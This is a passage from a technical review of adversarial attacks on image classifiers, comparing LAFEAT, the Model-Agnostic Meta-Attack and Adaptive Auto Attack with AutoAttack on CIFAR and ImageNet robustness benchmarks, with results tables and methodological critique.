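Once the head misclassifies the image, the attack sets β to 1 for that step and works on the final output alone. If the head later classifies the image correctly, the attack uses the head's output again. The attack stops as soon as the final output is wrong.

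LAFEAT's updates resemble APGD's. Each update adds three quarters of a new step, based on the gradient's sign, to one quarter of the previous update. The step size starts at twice the permitted change and falls linearly towards zero.

The best β differs between defences, so LAFEAT tries several values on each image, starting from 0.5. It also runs an untargeted attack, then targets each wrong class in turn with a loss that rises with the target's probability. The standard version takes 100 steps for each combination of 6 β values and 10 objectives (one untargeted and nine targeted on CIFAR-10), or at most 6,000 steps per image. A larger version takes 1,000 steps for each combination of 10 β values and the same 10 objectives, or at most 100,000.

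LAFEAT is a single attack in the sense defined earlier, but the trained heads and the choice of layer adapt it to each model.

### Results against AutoAttack

Yu and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 and 4 CIFAR-100 models and copied AutoAttack's results from its public results page in November 2020. Both attacks cover the full CIFAR test sets, so the comparison avoids the uncertainty about test images that affected MD's results on ImageNet.

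The table lists robust accuracies in percent, ordered by the gap for the standard version. A positive gap means LAFEAT was stronger. Some names also appear in the previous section's table, where they refer to different networks trained with the same method.

| Defence | AutoAttack | LAFEAT, 6,000 steps | Gap | LAFEAT, 100,000 steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized adversarial defence | 13.42 | 11.16 | +2.26 | 11.09 | +2.33 |
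| Adv-Interp | 36.45 | 35.24 | +1.21 | 35.14 | +1.31 |
| Manifold regularization | 1.35 | 0.22 | +1.13 | 0.21 | +1.14 |
| Sense | 34.22 | 33.39 | +0.83 | 33.33 | +0.89 |
| FeaScatter | 36.64 | 36.02 | +0.62 | 35.94 | +0.70 |
| Neural level sets | 40.22 | 39.81 | +0.41 | 39.77 | +0.45 |
| MMA | 40.21 | 39.84 | +0.37 | 39.74 | +0.47 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 0.28 | 0.06 | +0.22 | 0.03 | +0.25 |
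| Pre-training (CIFAR-100) | 28.42 | 28.25 | +0.17 | 28.23 | +0.19 |
| MART | 56.29 | 56.13 | +0.16 | 56.07 | +0.22 |
| Self-adaptive training | 53.33 | 53.19 | +0.14 | 53.19 | +0.14 |
| HYDRA | 57.14 | 57.02 | +0.12 | 56.98 | +0.16 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 54.80 | +0.12 | 54.74 | +0.18 |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.41 | 43.29 | +0.12 | 43.27 | +0.14 |
| RST | 59.53 | 59.42 | +0.11 | 59.37 | +0.16 |
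| TRADES | 53.08 | 52.98 | +0.10 | 52.94 | +0.14 |
| Robustness library | 49.21 | 49.11 | +0.10 | 49.09 | +0.12 |
| YOPO | 44.83 | 44.73 | +0.10 | 44.71 | +0.12 |
| Early stopping | 53.42 | 53.34 | +0.08 | 53.32 | +0.10 |
| Early stopping (CIFAR-100) | 18.95 | 18.87 | +0.08 | 18.86 | +0.09 |
| AWP | 60.04 | 59.97 | +0.07 | 59.94 | +0.10 |
| AWP (CIFAR-100) | 28.86 | 28.79 | +0.07 | 28.77 | +0.09 |
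| Progressive hardening (CIFAR-100) | 24.57 | 24.50 | +0.07 | 24.48 | +0.09 |
| AT-HE | 53.74 | 53.68 | +0.06 | 53.64 | +0.10 |

The seven defences from the first experiment all have gaps of at least 0.22 points. Among the other 17 models, only MMA has a gap above 0.17. LAFEAT's large advantages are therefore on defences whose intermediate layers were already known to be weak. On more conventional adversarially trained models, it usually succeeds on about ten additional images.

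LAFEAT also outperformed AutoAttack on Adv-Interp, Sense and FeaScatter, three models on which MD-MT had not. Robust accuracy under LAFEAT was lower than under MD-MT by 2.30, 1.48 and 0.70 points respectively. The two papers' AutoAttack figures for these models differ by at most three images, so the models are very probably the same.

The larger version takes up to 17 times as many steps as the standard one, but it broke at most ten more images on any model.

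According to Yu and colleagues, AutoAttack uses at most 8,300 forward passes per image, and standard LAFEAT at most 6,000. Counting only forward passes favours LAFEAT, because 5,000 of AutoAttack's come from Square Attack, which needs no backward passes. Every LAFEAT step needs one, so LAFEAT's maximum number of backward passes is higher than AutoAttack's.

They also measured speed on four models, using an untargeted LAFEAT with ten values of β. They reported that it needed between 4 and 160 steps per image to surpass an untargeted APGD attack run for 1,000 steps. Untargeted APGD was weaker than AutoAttack's APGD-T, so the result provides little evidence of LAFEAT's speed relative to the ensemble.

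### What the latent features contribute

Besides its heads, LAFEAT uses the scaled loss, the falling step size and multiple targets. Yu and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these four techniques on 14 CIFAR-10 defences and counted how many times each combination outperformed AutoAttack.

| Other techniques in use | Wins without heads | Wins with heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Scaled loss | 0 | 4 |
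| Falling step size | 1 | 5 |
| Multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Scaled loss, multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Falling step size, multiple targets | 3 | 7 |
| Scaled loss, falling step size | 5 | 8 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

The heads increased the number of wins in every row. They also lowered average robust accuracy more than any other technique that could have been added at the same point. But that average depends heavily on the choice of models, since seven of the 14 were the defences with weak intermediate layers. In the last row, a well-built PGD attack without heads beat AutoAttack on 9 of the 14.

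The heads made much less difference on a conventional model, a CIFAR-10 network that Yu and colleagues trained with standard adversarial training. PGD left 47.06% of images correctly classified, LAFEAT without heads left 41.21%, and LAFEAT with heads left 41.05%. The heads accounted for 0.16 points of the 6.01-point drop. Most of LAFEAT's gaps over AutoAttack on conventional models were no larger than that, so LAFEAT may have needed the heads to beat AutoAttack on some of them.

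Some of this benefit may come from searching over β rather than from the latent features, since each value of β gives the attack another run with a slightly different loss. An attack without heads has no β to vary, so a fair test would give it the same number of runs from different starting points.

Yu and colleagues trained a second network, including its intermediate heads in the adversarial training. Its robust accuracy under full LAFEAT was 41.26%, 0.21 points higher than the first network's. With only one network of each kind, a difference this small could be due to chance in training.

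### The TRADES leaderboard

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training. Its developers released a CIFAR-10 model and invited other researchers to attack it. They rank submissions by the model's robust accuracy on the submitted images, which they measure with their own script. The perturbation limit is 0.031, slightly below the usual 8/255, so robust accuracies are a little higher than they would be at 8/255.

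*LAFEAT attack*, the instructions that Yu, Gao and Xu published with their code, explains how to reproduce their result. The heads train for 100 epochs (passes over the training images), and the attack then runs for 1,000 steps per target. It leaves 52.94% of the images correctly classified, compared with 53.08% for AutoAttack. Yu, Gao and Xu also published the altered images, so anyone can check the result without training heads or running the attack.

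Yu and colleagues describe this result as level with the best on the leaderboard. A later copy of the leaderboard, in Ecosyste.ms' *TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization)*, shows that this was true only briefly, if at all. The CAA attack reached 52.94% on December 14, 2020, and a second entry of EWR-PGD reached 52.92% six days later. When its paper appeared in April 2021, LAFEAT would have shared second place, two images behind the leader. The copy includes entries up to August 2021 but none for LAFEAT.

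### The cost of training heads for every model

Ye Liu and colleagues object that LAFEAT is impractical for routine evaluation. They call the time and memory it requires "unacceptable" because it needs new modules for each model, and add that the original training set is often unavailable. Liu also submitted EWR-PGD to the TRADES leaderboard.

The complaint about memory is weak, since Yu and colleagues report that the heads add at most 0.008% overhead and do not noticeably slow the attack steps.

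The figure of 6,000 forward passes per image leaves out the compute needed to train the heads. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 epochs require 5 million forward passes through the network. The backward passes take little compute because they only need to reach the heads. On the TRADES model, 5,298 images withstand the standard attack, which uses all 6,000 forward passes on each of them, or almost 32 million in total. Training therefore adds about 16% to the forward passes. This percentage would be higher if the evaluator tested only a few hundred images, since training the heads takes the same compute however many images are tested. Any comparison of compute should include training, along with the search for the best layer where the evaluator needs one.

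Lack of access to the training data matters less in the white-box setting, and the models in these comparisons were trained on public datasets. Without the original training images, an evaluator could train the heads on the images under attack. Yu and colleagues saw almost no difference in attack strength when they had enough of these images. Training on them would not invalidate the results, since anyone can still check the altered images on the unmodified model.

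The heads make LAFEAT less convenient as a standard test. An evaluator can run AutoAttack on any classifier without access to its intermediate layers, but LAFEAT requires that access and a place to attach a head in each new network design. Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT only on CIFAR, and training heads on ImageNet, which is much larger, would take more computation.

An attack can also match many of LAFEAT's results without heads. Liu and colleagues tested their own attack, which trains no additional modules, on 20 of the same models. On 16 of them, robust accuracy under their attack was within 0.07 points of that under standard LAFEAT. LAFEAT was stronger by 0.29 to 0.97 points on the other four (FeaScatter, Sense, manifold regularization and Adv-Interp). Training the heads is therefore most useful when an evaluator suspects that a defence has only flattened the final loss.

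## The Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack, which learns its own update rule

LAFEAT changes the loss that PGD follows but still steps along the sign of the gradient. The Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) replaces that step with a small neural network, trained on practice attacks against several defences to decide how to move each pixel value. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) tests it on 12 CIFAR-10 defences and reports that it leaves lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all of them. The difference is 40 images in 10,000 on a model trained with label smoothing and at most 15 on each of the other 11. Much of the attack's strength comes from its ODI starting points, and the learned network adds 5 to 18 misclassified images per model.

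### Learned optimizers before MAMA

The sign step ignores the size of the gradient and all earlier gradients. If the gradient for a pixel value keeps changing sign, PGD therefore moves that value back and forth by the full step size. APGD's momentum and shrinking steps are designed by hand to correct this. A learned optimizer is a network that is trained to correct it, by running many optimizations and adjusting the network's weights to improve the results.

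MAMA's design goes back to *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), which used a learned optimizer to train other neural networks. The paper introduced an optimizer network that updates each parameter separately, based on that parameter's gradient and a separate memory of its earlier steps. The same network weights are used for every parameter, so the optimizer stays small even when it updates thousands of parameters at once.

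Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, applied the idea to attacks on image classifiers. They wanted a stronger attack to use during adversarial training, and trained the optimizer and the classifier together. For each pixel value, their network keeps a memory h of ten numbers. It combines h with the current gradient g and computes the update δ from the result:

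- h ← tanh( U·g + W·h )
- δ = tanh( V·h )

U and V have 10 weights each and W has 100, so the rule has 120 parameters. Xiong and Hsieh left out the constant terms that such networks normally include. With them, the network would keep moving the image even when the gradient and the memory were both zero, and so push it away from a maximum it had already found.

They also used the learned rule as an attack by itself. The table shows robust accuracies in percent for four CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The learned rule took 10 steps per image in training. The last column gives results for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a margin loss instead of cross-entropy.

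| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | Learned rule, 10 steps | Learned rule, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 42.32 | 41.07 | 40.70 | 40.75 | 42.26 |
| Adversarial training with the learned rule | 44.98 | 43.21 | 42.89 | 42.89 | 43.67 |
| TRADES with PGD | 48.83 | 48.38 | 48.27 | 48.30 | 45.94 |
| TRADES with the learned rule | 50.23 | 49.49 | 49.28 | 49.42 | 47.23 |

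In 10 steps, the learned rule came within 0.4 points of 100-step PGD. In 40 steps, it matched or slightly beat 100-step PGD on all four networks. Its advantage was therefore mainly speed. Part of the advantage may also reflect a weak baseline, since PGD used a constant step size here and the learned rule could vary its own. On MNIST, Xiong and Hsieh found that just choosing a new step size for PGD at each step lowered robust accuracy from 87.33% to 86.09%.

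A better optimizer helps little if it maximizes the wrong loss. In the two TRADES rows, changing the loss lowered robust accuracy by more than two points relative to 100-step PGD, while changing the update rule lowered it by at most 0.14 points.

### How MAMA's optimizer works

MAMA's update has the same form as PGD's:

x ← clip( x + α · g )

In MAMA, g is the output of a two-layer LSTM with 20 hidden units per layer, rather than the sign of the gradient as in PGD. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that control what it adds to its memory, what it keeps and what it passes on, so it can respond to a long history of gradients in ways that a fixed momentum term cannot. With one gradient as input and one update as output, this network has about 5,000 weights, some 40 times as many as Xiong and Hsieh's. The classifier under attack is far larger, so running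 the LSTM adds little computation to each step.

To train the optimizer, MAMA's developers run it for T steps on a batch of images and adjust its weights φ to raise the classifier's loss along the way. In outline, they maximize

Σ L(x_t, y) − c · ‖g_t − s_t‖², summed over the steps t = 1, …, T and averaged over the images

Here L is the attack's loss, g_t is the direction the network outputs, and s_t is the direction PGD would take from the same point. Counting the loss at every step, not just the last, rewards an optimizer that makes progress early.

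The second term penalizes the network for departing from PGD's direction. An untrained LSTM produces more or less arbitrary directions, and the loss after many such steps is little help in identifying which of them were bad. PGD's direction gives the network a sensible target at each step. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. If c were zero, the network would have to learn gradient ascent from the loss alone. A very large c would make it reproduce PGD, but at moderate values it can depart from PGD wherever the gain in loss outweighs the penalty.

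Clipping also makes the optimizer harder to train. Suppose an attack may change a pixel value by at most 8, has already raised it by 6, and the optimizer's next update would add 4. Clipping reduces the total change from 10 to 8. An update of 3.9 or 4.1 would give the same result, so the derivative of the result with respect to the update is zero, and the optimizer's weights receive no training signal from that pixel value. Strong L-infinity attacks push many pixel values to the edge of the permitted range, so much of the signal would disappear.

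MAMA avoids this problem with a straight-through estimator. It clips the image as usual, but computes the gradients for training the optimizer as if clipping had left the value unchanged, so the derivative in the example becomes 1 instead of 0. That derivative is incorrect for clipping, but the network can learn from it whether a larger or smaller value would have raised the loss. The approximation affects only how well the optimizer learns. The attack still clips exactly, so the altered images always stay within the limit.

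### One optimizer per defence or one for all

The paper presents two versions of the attack. BMA trains a separate optimizer for each defence and uses it only against that defence. MAMA trains one optimizer on several defences and uses it against both those defences and others not used in training.

BMA's optimizer can adapt to the peculiarities of one model, but the evaluator has to train a new optimizer for each model. LAFEAT is inconvenient in the same way, because it needs new heads for each network. MAMA's optimizer needs training only once, provided that the learned update rule carries over to new defences.

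MAMA's training imitates this situation by dividing the available defences into a meta-train set and a meta-test set. Suppose defences A, B and C are in the meta-train set and D is in the meta-test set. MAMA first computes a small change to the optimizer's weights that would improve its attacks on A, B and C, then measures how well the changed optimizer attacks D. The actual update aims to improve both results, so it favours changes that also help on D over those that only exploit a quirk of A. Despite its name, the meta-test set is part of training, and it is not the set of defences on which the paper reports its results.

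*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) has a similar goal for attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack. The attack learns how to draw its random changes by training on models whose gradients are available, then applies what it learned to unseen models that it can query only a limited number of times.

Such transfer is not guaranteed. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks*, trained an LSTM optimizer to fit a small digit classifier in 100 steps. It did well around that length, but ordinary optimizers outperformed it in longer runs. It also did poorly on altered versions of the classifier, especially one with a different activation function. However, training a network changes a good deal as it proceeds, while an attack on an image is shorter and more uniform.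 Xiong and Hsieh's optimizer, trained on 10-step attacks, still improved when they ran it for 40 steps.

### Results against AutoAttack

MAMA outperformed AutoAttack on each of the 12 CIFAR-10 defences, by 0.03 to 0.40 percentage points. The largest gap was on the label-smoothing model. On the other 11, the gap was 0.03 to 0.15 points, or 3 to 15 more misclassified images out of 10,000. MAMA took 2,000 steps per image, and AutoAttack takes about 7,400 forward passes, according to MAMA's developers.

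These gaps are close to those of LAFEAT on conventional adversarially trained models, where LAFEAT usually succeeded on 6 to 17 more images than AutoAttack. LAFEAT improves PGD's loss and the Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack improves its update step, and both give slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gaps shrink to between 0.00 and 0.05 points, with MAMA only matching AutoAttack at the lower end. The smaller gaps could mean that a learned rule helps less on these datasets, or that AutoAttack had left fewer vulnerable images to find. They are not evidence that AutoAttack seriously overestimates the robustness of the models tested.

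### How much comes from ODI

MAMA starts from ODI points, which already make PGD much stronger. To separate out the effect of the learned rule, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* includes an attack with the same starting points and the same 2,000 steps but an ordinary update. The attack with the ordinary update came close to AutoAttack on most of the 12 defences and beat it on two. The learned rule lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.18 percentage points.

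The attack needed both ODI and the learned update rule to beat AutoAttack on every model. On the ten models where ODI alone did not beat AutoAttack, the learned rule found the last few adversarial examples needed. It added only a few because PGD with ODI had already found nearly all of them.

An earlier result fits this account. The tuned ODI attack of Tashiro and colleagues broke four more images in 10,000 than AutoAttack did on a CIFAR-10 model from Madry's laboratory, assuming both groups tested the same network, which seems very likely. The ODI attack used the plain sign step and relied on its starting points and a simple step-size schedule. The step size was 8/255 for the first third of the run, a tenth of that for the second third and a hundredth of it for the last.

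The learned rule's contribution is probably real, though its exact size on any one model is uncertain. ODI draws its directions at random, so repeated runs of the same attack differ a little. When Tashiro and colleagues ran their 20-step ODI attack five times with 20 restarts, accuracy ranged from 44.45% to 44.50%. Across ten settings of the initialization, the best and worst of five runs differed by at most 0.12 points, so a single gain of 0.05 points could be luck at that budget. With 3,000 steps per image, however, their results varied by only about 0.01 points, and MAMA's 2,000 steps are much nearer to that. The learned rule also did better in all 12 comparisons, which would happen only about once in 4,000 tries if each were a coin toss.

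Other changes to an ODI attack can improve it as much as the learned rule does. Tashiro and colleagues also tried choosing starting points in the manner of MultiTargeted, pushing the image towards one particular wrong class instead of in a random direction. With the same number of steps, this lowered the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 44.45% to 44.33%. This 0.12-point drop is in the middle of the range that the learned rule achieved, and it required no training.

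### Other replacements for the sign step

Xie and colleagues replaced the sign step with Adam, a standard optimizer that averages past gradients and scales each step by their typical size. With 100 steps per attack, Adam did not significantly improve results on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models. Giving the attack a memory is therefore not enough, and if MAMA's network does better, it must use its memory differently from Adam.

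Wang and colleagues searched for a formula instead of training a network. Their program assembles update rules from elementary operations such as addition, square root and sign, discards those that fail a quick test of whether they point roughly along the gradient, and tries the rest. After 128 evaluations on the CIFAR-10 model RST, it selected a rule that uses a logarithm where PGD uses the sign. The researchers then compared this rule with PGD and APGD on nine defences, running each attack once for 100 steps.

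The searched rule broke 0.37 to 0.90 points more images than PGD on every model. It matched APGD on one model and beat it by 0.01 to 0.13 points on the other eight. So a formula found by search and a trained network, developed separately, each improved on a good hand-designed attack by roughly a tenth of a point. That may be about as much as a better update rule can gain on adversarially trained models.

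Its lead over APGD was largest on RST, the model used for the search, at 0.13 points, and averaged about 0.05 points on the eight others. One model is weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if an update rule partly adapts to the defence on which it was developed. MAMA's split into meta-train and meta-test sets is meant to reduce such adaptation.

The searched rule was still weaker than AutoAttack on RST, where it left about 61.65% of images correctly classified, around two points more than AutoAttack does. It ran once per image, without ODI, restarts or a change of target.

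### The label-smoothing model

The 0.40-point gap comes from a model that ordinary gradient attacks are known to have trouble with. As the Margin Decomposition experiments showed, label smoothing can make a network look more robust to PGD than it is. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reaches the same conclusion and reports that larger steps, restarts and different ways of choosing the starting point defeat the effect. An ODI attack with many restarts uses the last two by design.

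These, rather than the learned rule, seem to account for most of the gap, because the learned rule added at most 0.18 points on any model. ODI with an ordinary update must therefore have already beaten AutoAttack by at least 0.22 points on the label-smoothing model. AutoAttack's gradient attacks offer little protection against this problem, since APGD-CE runs only once per image and APGD-T only once per target.

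A gap of this size matters for judging label smoothing as a defence. The model comes from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), which compared many small choices in adversarial training and recommended moderate smoothing. In its tests of two fast forms of adversarial training, smoothing of strength 0.1 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.06% to 44.50% and from 45.66% to 45.91%. These gains of 0.44 and 0.25 points are about as large as MAMA's advantage over AutoAttack on the label-smoothing model, so some of the apparent benefit could come from images that AutoAttack failed to break. Checking this would require running MAMA on matching networks trained with and without smoothing, because MAMA also breaks a few more images than AutoAttack on models trained without smoothing.

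Stronger smoothing can distort an evaluation more. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately built a training method that masks gradients by combining a one-step attack, large random starting changes and label smoothing. The resulting model appeared highly robust because attacks on it failed to make progress. For such a model, the error in measured robustness would be much larger than a few tenths of a point.

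### Training and testing on the same images

MAMA's optimizer was trained on some of the same CIFAR-10 images used to compare MAMA with AutoAttack. In most of machine learning, this overlap would be a serious flaw, because a model can score well on its training examples by memorizing them, without learning anything general.

Here, as with LAFEAT's heads, it does not affect whether the reported successes are genuine, since anyone can still check the altered images.

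The overlap matters for a different claim, that MAMA would do equally well on new images, but memorization probably contributes little to its results. The optimizer receives only the gradient for one pixel value at a time, never an image or a label, and it uses the same 5,000 or so weights for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image and for every image in the set. It can learn how large gradients on these defences tend to be, or after how many steps they tend to change sign, but it has almost no way to recognize a particular image.

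Overlap between defences is the more plausible cause of an inflated result. Gradients from the same model resemble one another across images far more than gradients from differently trained models do. The searched formula's larger lead on RST and the LSTM optimizer's trouble with altered classifiers also both involve a change of model. An evaluator testing a new defence with MAMA should therefore look at its results on defences not used in training.

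## Adaptive Auto Attack, which reuses what worked on earlier images

Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) learns during the evaluation, from the images it has already broken on the model under test, whereas the Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack learns from practice attacks beforehand. Liu and colleagues modified PGD with ODI so that it uses earlier successes to choose later starting directions and gradually stops attacking the images that look hardest to break. In the main comparison, A3 gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 models, by about 0.1 percentage points on average, and used roughly a tenth of the forward passes on most of them.

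Despite its name, A3 contains none of AutoAttack's four components. It is also unrelated to Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that searches for an attack tailored to each defence.

### Biased starting directions

ODI pushes the logits along a random direction w, which has one entry per class. A positive entry raises that class's logit at the starting point, and a negative entry lowers it. Each entry averages zero over many draws, and would also average about zero among successful runs if the direction made no difference.

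Liu and colleagues checked this on 11 CIFAR-10 models. They ran ODI with 50 restarts per image, using 7 steps to reach each starting point and 30 steps to attack from it, and kept the w of every successful run. They then averaged two of its entries, the one for the true class and the one for the class that the model ended up predicting. The averages differed from zero in a way that depended on the model:

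- On most models, the true-class entry was negative on average and the wrong-class entry positive. Such a start already moves the image towards a mistake.
- On FeaScatter and Adv-Interp, both entries were positive. Successful runs tended to begin by raising the true class's logit, which is the opposite of what the attack is trying to achieve.
- On the manifold regularization model, the true-class entry was positive and the wrong-class entry negative, so successful runs tended to begin by moving away from the mistake they later produced.

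Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in the last two groups. Their result for Adv-Interp is consistent with Ma and colleagues' earlier finding that the model's true-class gradient is misleading.

*Supplementary Material for “Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack”* (2022) groups the averages by the wrong class each image ended in. On Adv-Interp, the true-class entry averaged between 0.22 and 0.31 for each of the nine wrong classes. On AWP, a more conventional model, the wrong-class entry averaged only 0.10 for images that ended in the runner-up class, which is the wrong class with the highest logit on the original image. It averaged 0.54 for images that ended in the class with the next-highest logit. Apparently, an image needs a much weaker push to reach the runner-up than to reach another class.

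Some of this bias is a selection effect. Pushing an image towards "cat" makes it more likely to be classified as a cat, so the "cat" entries will be positive among runs with that result, even if the push does not increase the total number of successes. The averages alone therefore do not prove that a biased start makes a better attack.

### Choosing the later directions

A3's first run on each image uses ordinary ODI. It then collects the directions of all successful runs in a set W and reduces them to one sign per class:

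κ(c) = sign( Σ w(c) ), summed over all w in W

Before adding the entries, the attack presumably has to put the true class in the same position for every image and order the wrong classes by their logits, as in the supplement. Otherwise the sum would mix one image's true class with another's wrong class.

In every later run, A3 builds a new direction from these signs:

- The true class gets a random number between −0.5 and 0.1 if its κ is negative, and between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive.
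- One randomly chosen wrong class gets −0.8 if its κ is negative, and 0.8 if it is positive.
- Every other class gets a random number between −1 and 1, as in ODI.

Suppose three runs have succeeded, with true-class entries of −0.6, 0.2 and −0.3. Their sum is −0.7, so κ is negative and the true-class entry of the next direction lies between −0.5 and 0.1. If the entries for the chosen wrong class are 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4, their sum is positive, so the next entry for that class is 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the other eight entries remain fully random, which keeps the starting points varied.

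A3 takes seven gradient steps along this direction, then runs PGD on the margin loss. In each run, the step size follows half a cosine wave, falling from ε, the full permitted change, almost to zero.

The method assumes that the bias is a property of the model rather than of individual images. A3 takes the directions in W from images it attacked successfully early on and applies them to the rest. This reuse also makes an image's result depend slightly on which other images are in the test set.

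### Dropping the images with the lowest loss

Most attacks give every unbroken image the same number of steps. Many of these images are robust, so the steps used on them achieve nothing. Liu and colleagues found that the margin loss gives a rough early indication of which images are robust.

They attacked five models with ODI for 2,000 steps per image, and labelled an image easy if the attack succeeded and hard if it didn't. They then repeated the attack and recorded how the easy images ranked by loss. The easy images ranked in about the top 60% after 100 steps, and in the top 5% or even the top 0.1% later in the attack. Loss therefore separates the two groups poorly at first and much better later, which is a reason to drop few images early and many late.

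At the start of each restart, A3 sorts the images by loss and drops those with the lowest loss. The share it drops rises by 10 percentage points per restart up to 90%, then to 93.5% and 97%. The attack also lengthens from 25 to 50 steps, in increments of 5.

The table gives an example for a test set of 10,000 images, of which the model classifies 8,500 correctly before any attack. It assumes that the first run leaves 5,000 unbroken and that later runs break too few to change the totals much. The percentages here apply to unbroken images. If they applied to all 10,000, the broken images would fill the top of the ranking and the later restarts would have nothing left to attack. Steps per image include the seven for initialization.

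| Restart | Share dropped | Images attacked | Steps per image | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first run) | 0% | 8,500 | up to 32 | up to 272,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 4,500 | 37 | 166,500 |
| 2 | 20% | 4,000 | 42 | 168,000 |
| 3 | 30% | 3,500 | 47 | 164,500 |
| 4 | 40% | 3,000 | 52 | 156,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 2,500 | 57 | 142,500 |
| 6 | 60% | 2,000 | 57 | 114,000 |
| 7 | 70% | 1,500 | 57 | 85,500 |
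| 8 | 80% | 1,000 | 57 | 57,000 |
| 9 | 90% | 500 | 57 | 28,500 |
| 10 | 93.5% | 325 | 57 | 18,525 |
| 11 | 97% | 150 | 57 | 8,550 |

Restarts 1 to 11 take about 1.1 million steps, compared with about 2.9 million if no images were dropped and all 5,000 were attacked in every restart. An image that stays in the top 3% by loss receives 609 steps over the 12 runs, while one that ranks in the bottom tenth after the first run receives 32.

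Once A3 has reached 97%, it can run 33 more restarts on the remaining 150 images with the same computation as one restart on all 5,000. It seems to do this, although Liu and colleagues do not give the number of restarts. They report 1.78 million backward passes on the TRADES model. By the same arithmetic, the schedule up to the first restart at 97% would take at most about 1.5 million of these, and the rest would be enough for about 30 more restarts on the most promising images.

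### Results on 47 models

The main comparison covers 35 models for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for 11 of the CIFAR-10 models. A positive gap means A3 was stronger than AutoAttack. ODI ran with 100 attack steps per image, in four restarts of 25 steps each.

| Defence | ODI | AutoAttack | A3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularization | 19.73 | 1.35 | 0.89 | +0.46 |
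| Neural level sets | 40.23 | 40.22 | 39.83 | +0.39 |
| FeaScatter | 42.91 | 36.62 | 36.31 | +0.31 |
| Adv-Interp | 49.35 | 36.45 | 36.21 | +0.24 |
| MMA | 42.42 | 41.51 | 41.27 | +0.24 |
| Sense | 43.15 | 34.22 | 34.00 | +0.22 |
| Pre-training | 55.32 | 54.92 | 54.76 | +0.16 |
| Geometry | 59.59 | 59.64 | 59.53 | +0.11 |
| RST | 59.44 | 59.53 | 59.42 | +0.11 |
| TRADES | 53.31 | 53.08 | 53.01 | +0.07 |
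| AWP | 60.23 | 60.04 | 59.98 | +0.06 |

On 27 of the 35 CIFAR-10 models, the gap was between 0.05 and 0.15 points, or 5 to 15 images. It exceeded 0.2 points only on the first six models in the table, all of which were among the seven defences where LAFEAT had its largest gaps. (Liu and colleagues print a gap of 0.33 for FeaScatter, but their accuracies differ by 0.31.) On the manifold regularization model, the gap was 0.46 points, or 46 images. AutoAttack had left only 135 images unbroken on that model, so A3 broke at least a third of them.

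A3 also used 5.2 to 5.5 million backward passes on three of these six models (FeaScatter, Adv-Interp and Sense), compared with at most 2.2 million on any other model. Fewer images survive on these three than on most models, so the same schedule should have needed fewer passes. A3 must have run many more restarts on them or dropped fewer images, although Liu and colleagues describe the settings as identical for all models.

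Plain ODI beat AutoAttack by five images on Geometry and nine on RST, so A3's two strategies were not needed to outperform the ensemble on those models. A3 broke six more images than ODI on Geometry and two more on RST, but it also took more steps. ODI had also beaten AutoAttack on two defences in the Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack's tests.

The advantage is smaller on other data. On CIFAR-100 the gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 points. Liu and colleagues also ran 14 tests on ImageNet, on MNIST and with the attacker limited by Euclidean distance instead of the largest change to any pixel value. Two were ties, one of them on an undefended network that both attacks reduced to 0% accuracy. The gap was at most 0.08 points in 11 of the others and 0.14 points, or seven of 5,000 images, in the last, which used a small ImageNet network.

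Researchers still commonly refer to A3. For example, *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists it with LAFEAT among the attacks that strengthened evaluation after AutoAttack.

### What each strategy contributes

Liu and colleagues tested the starting directions alone by comparing three versions of the attack on 11 CIFAR-10 models, without dropping any images. One used random ODI directions, one used A3's adaptive directions, and one reversed the adaptive directions. Each version ran five restarts of 30 steps, with ten steps of initialization.

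The adaptive version was the strongest on every model and the reversed version the weakest. Since the three differed only in their directions, the bias in successful starts is more than a selection effect. On seven of the models, the adaptive directions lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18 points relative to ODI. The other four had larger differences:

| Defence | Reversed | Random (ODI) | Adaptive |
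|---|---|---|---|
| FeaScatter | 40.90 | 38.68 | 38.29 |
| Sense | 41.14 | 37.95 | 37.19 |
| Adv-Interp | 55.47 | 42.52 | 40.01 |
| Manifold regularization | 24.82 | 9.99 | 7.75 |

On all four, a bad direction hurt far more than a good one helped. ODI's random directions include enough good ones that it already gets most of the benefit.

These results also show that ODI's performance depends on its settings. On Adv-Interp, ODI left 42.52% of images correctly classified here but 49.35% in the main comparison, where it used two initialization steps per restart instead of ten, and four shorter restarts instead of five. That 6.83-point difference is larger than the 2.51 points gained from adaptive directions. A3 takes seven initialization steps, so part of its lead over ODI in the main comparison probably comes from the longer initialization.

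A second experiment added the two strategies one at a time to ordinary PGD and to ODI, with 500 steps per image. The AutoAttack figures come from the main comparison.

| Attack | RLPE | Self-adaptive training | OAAT | FeaScatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
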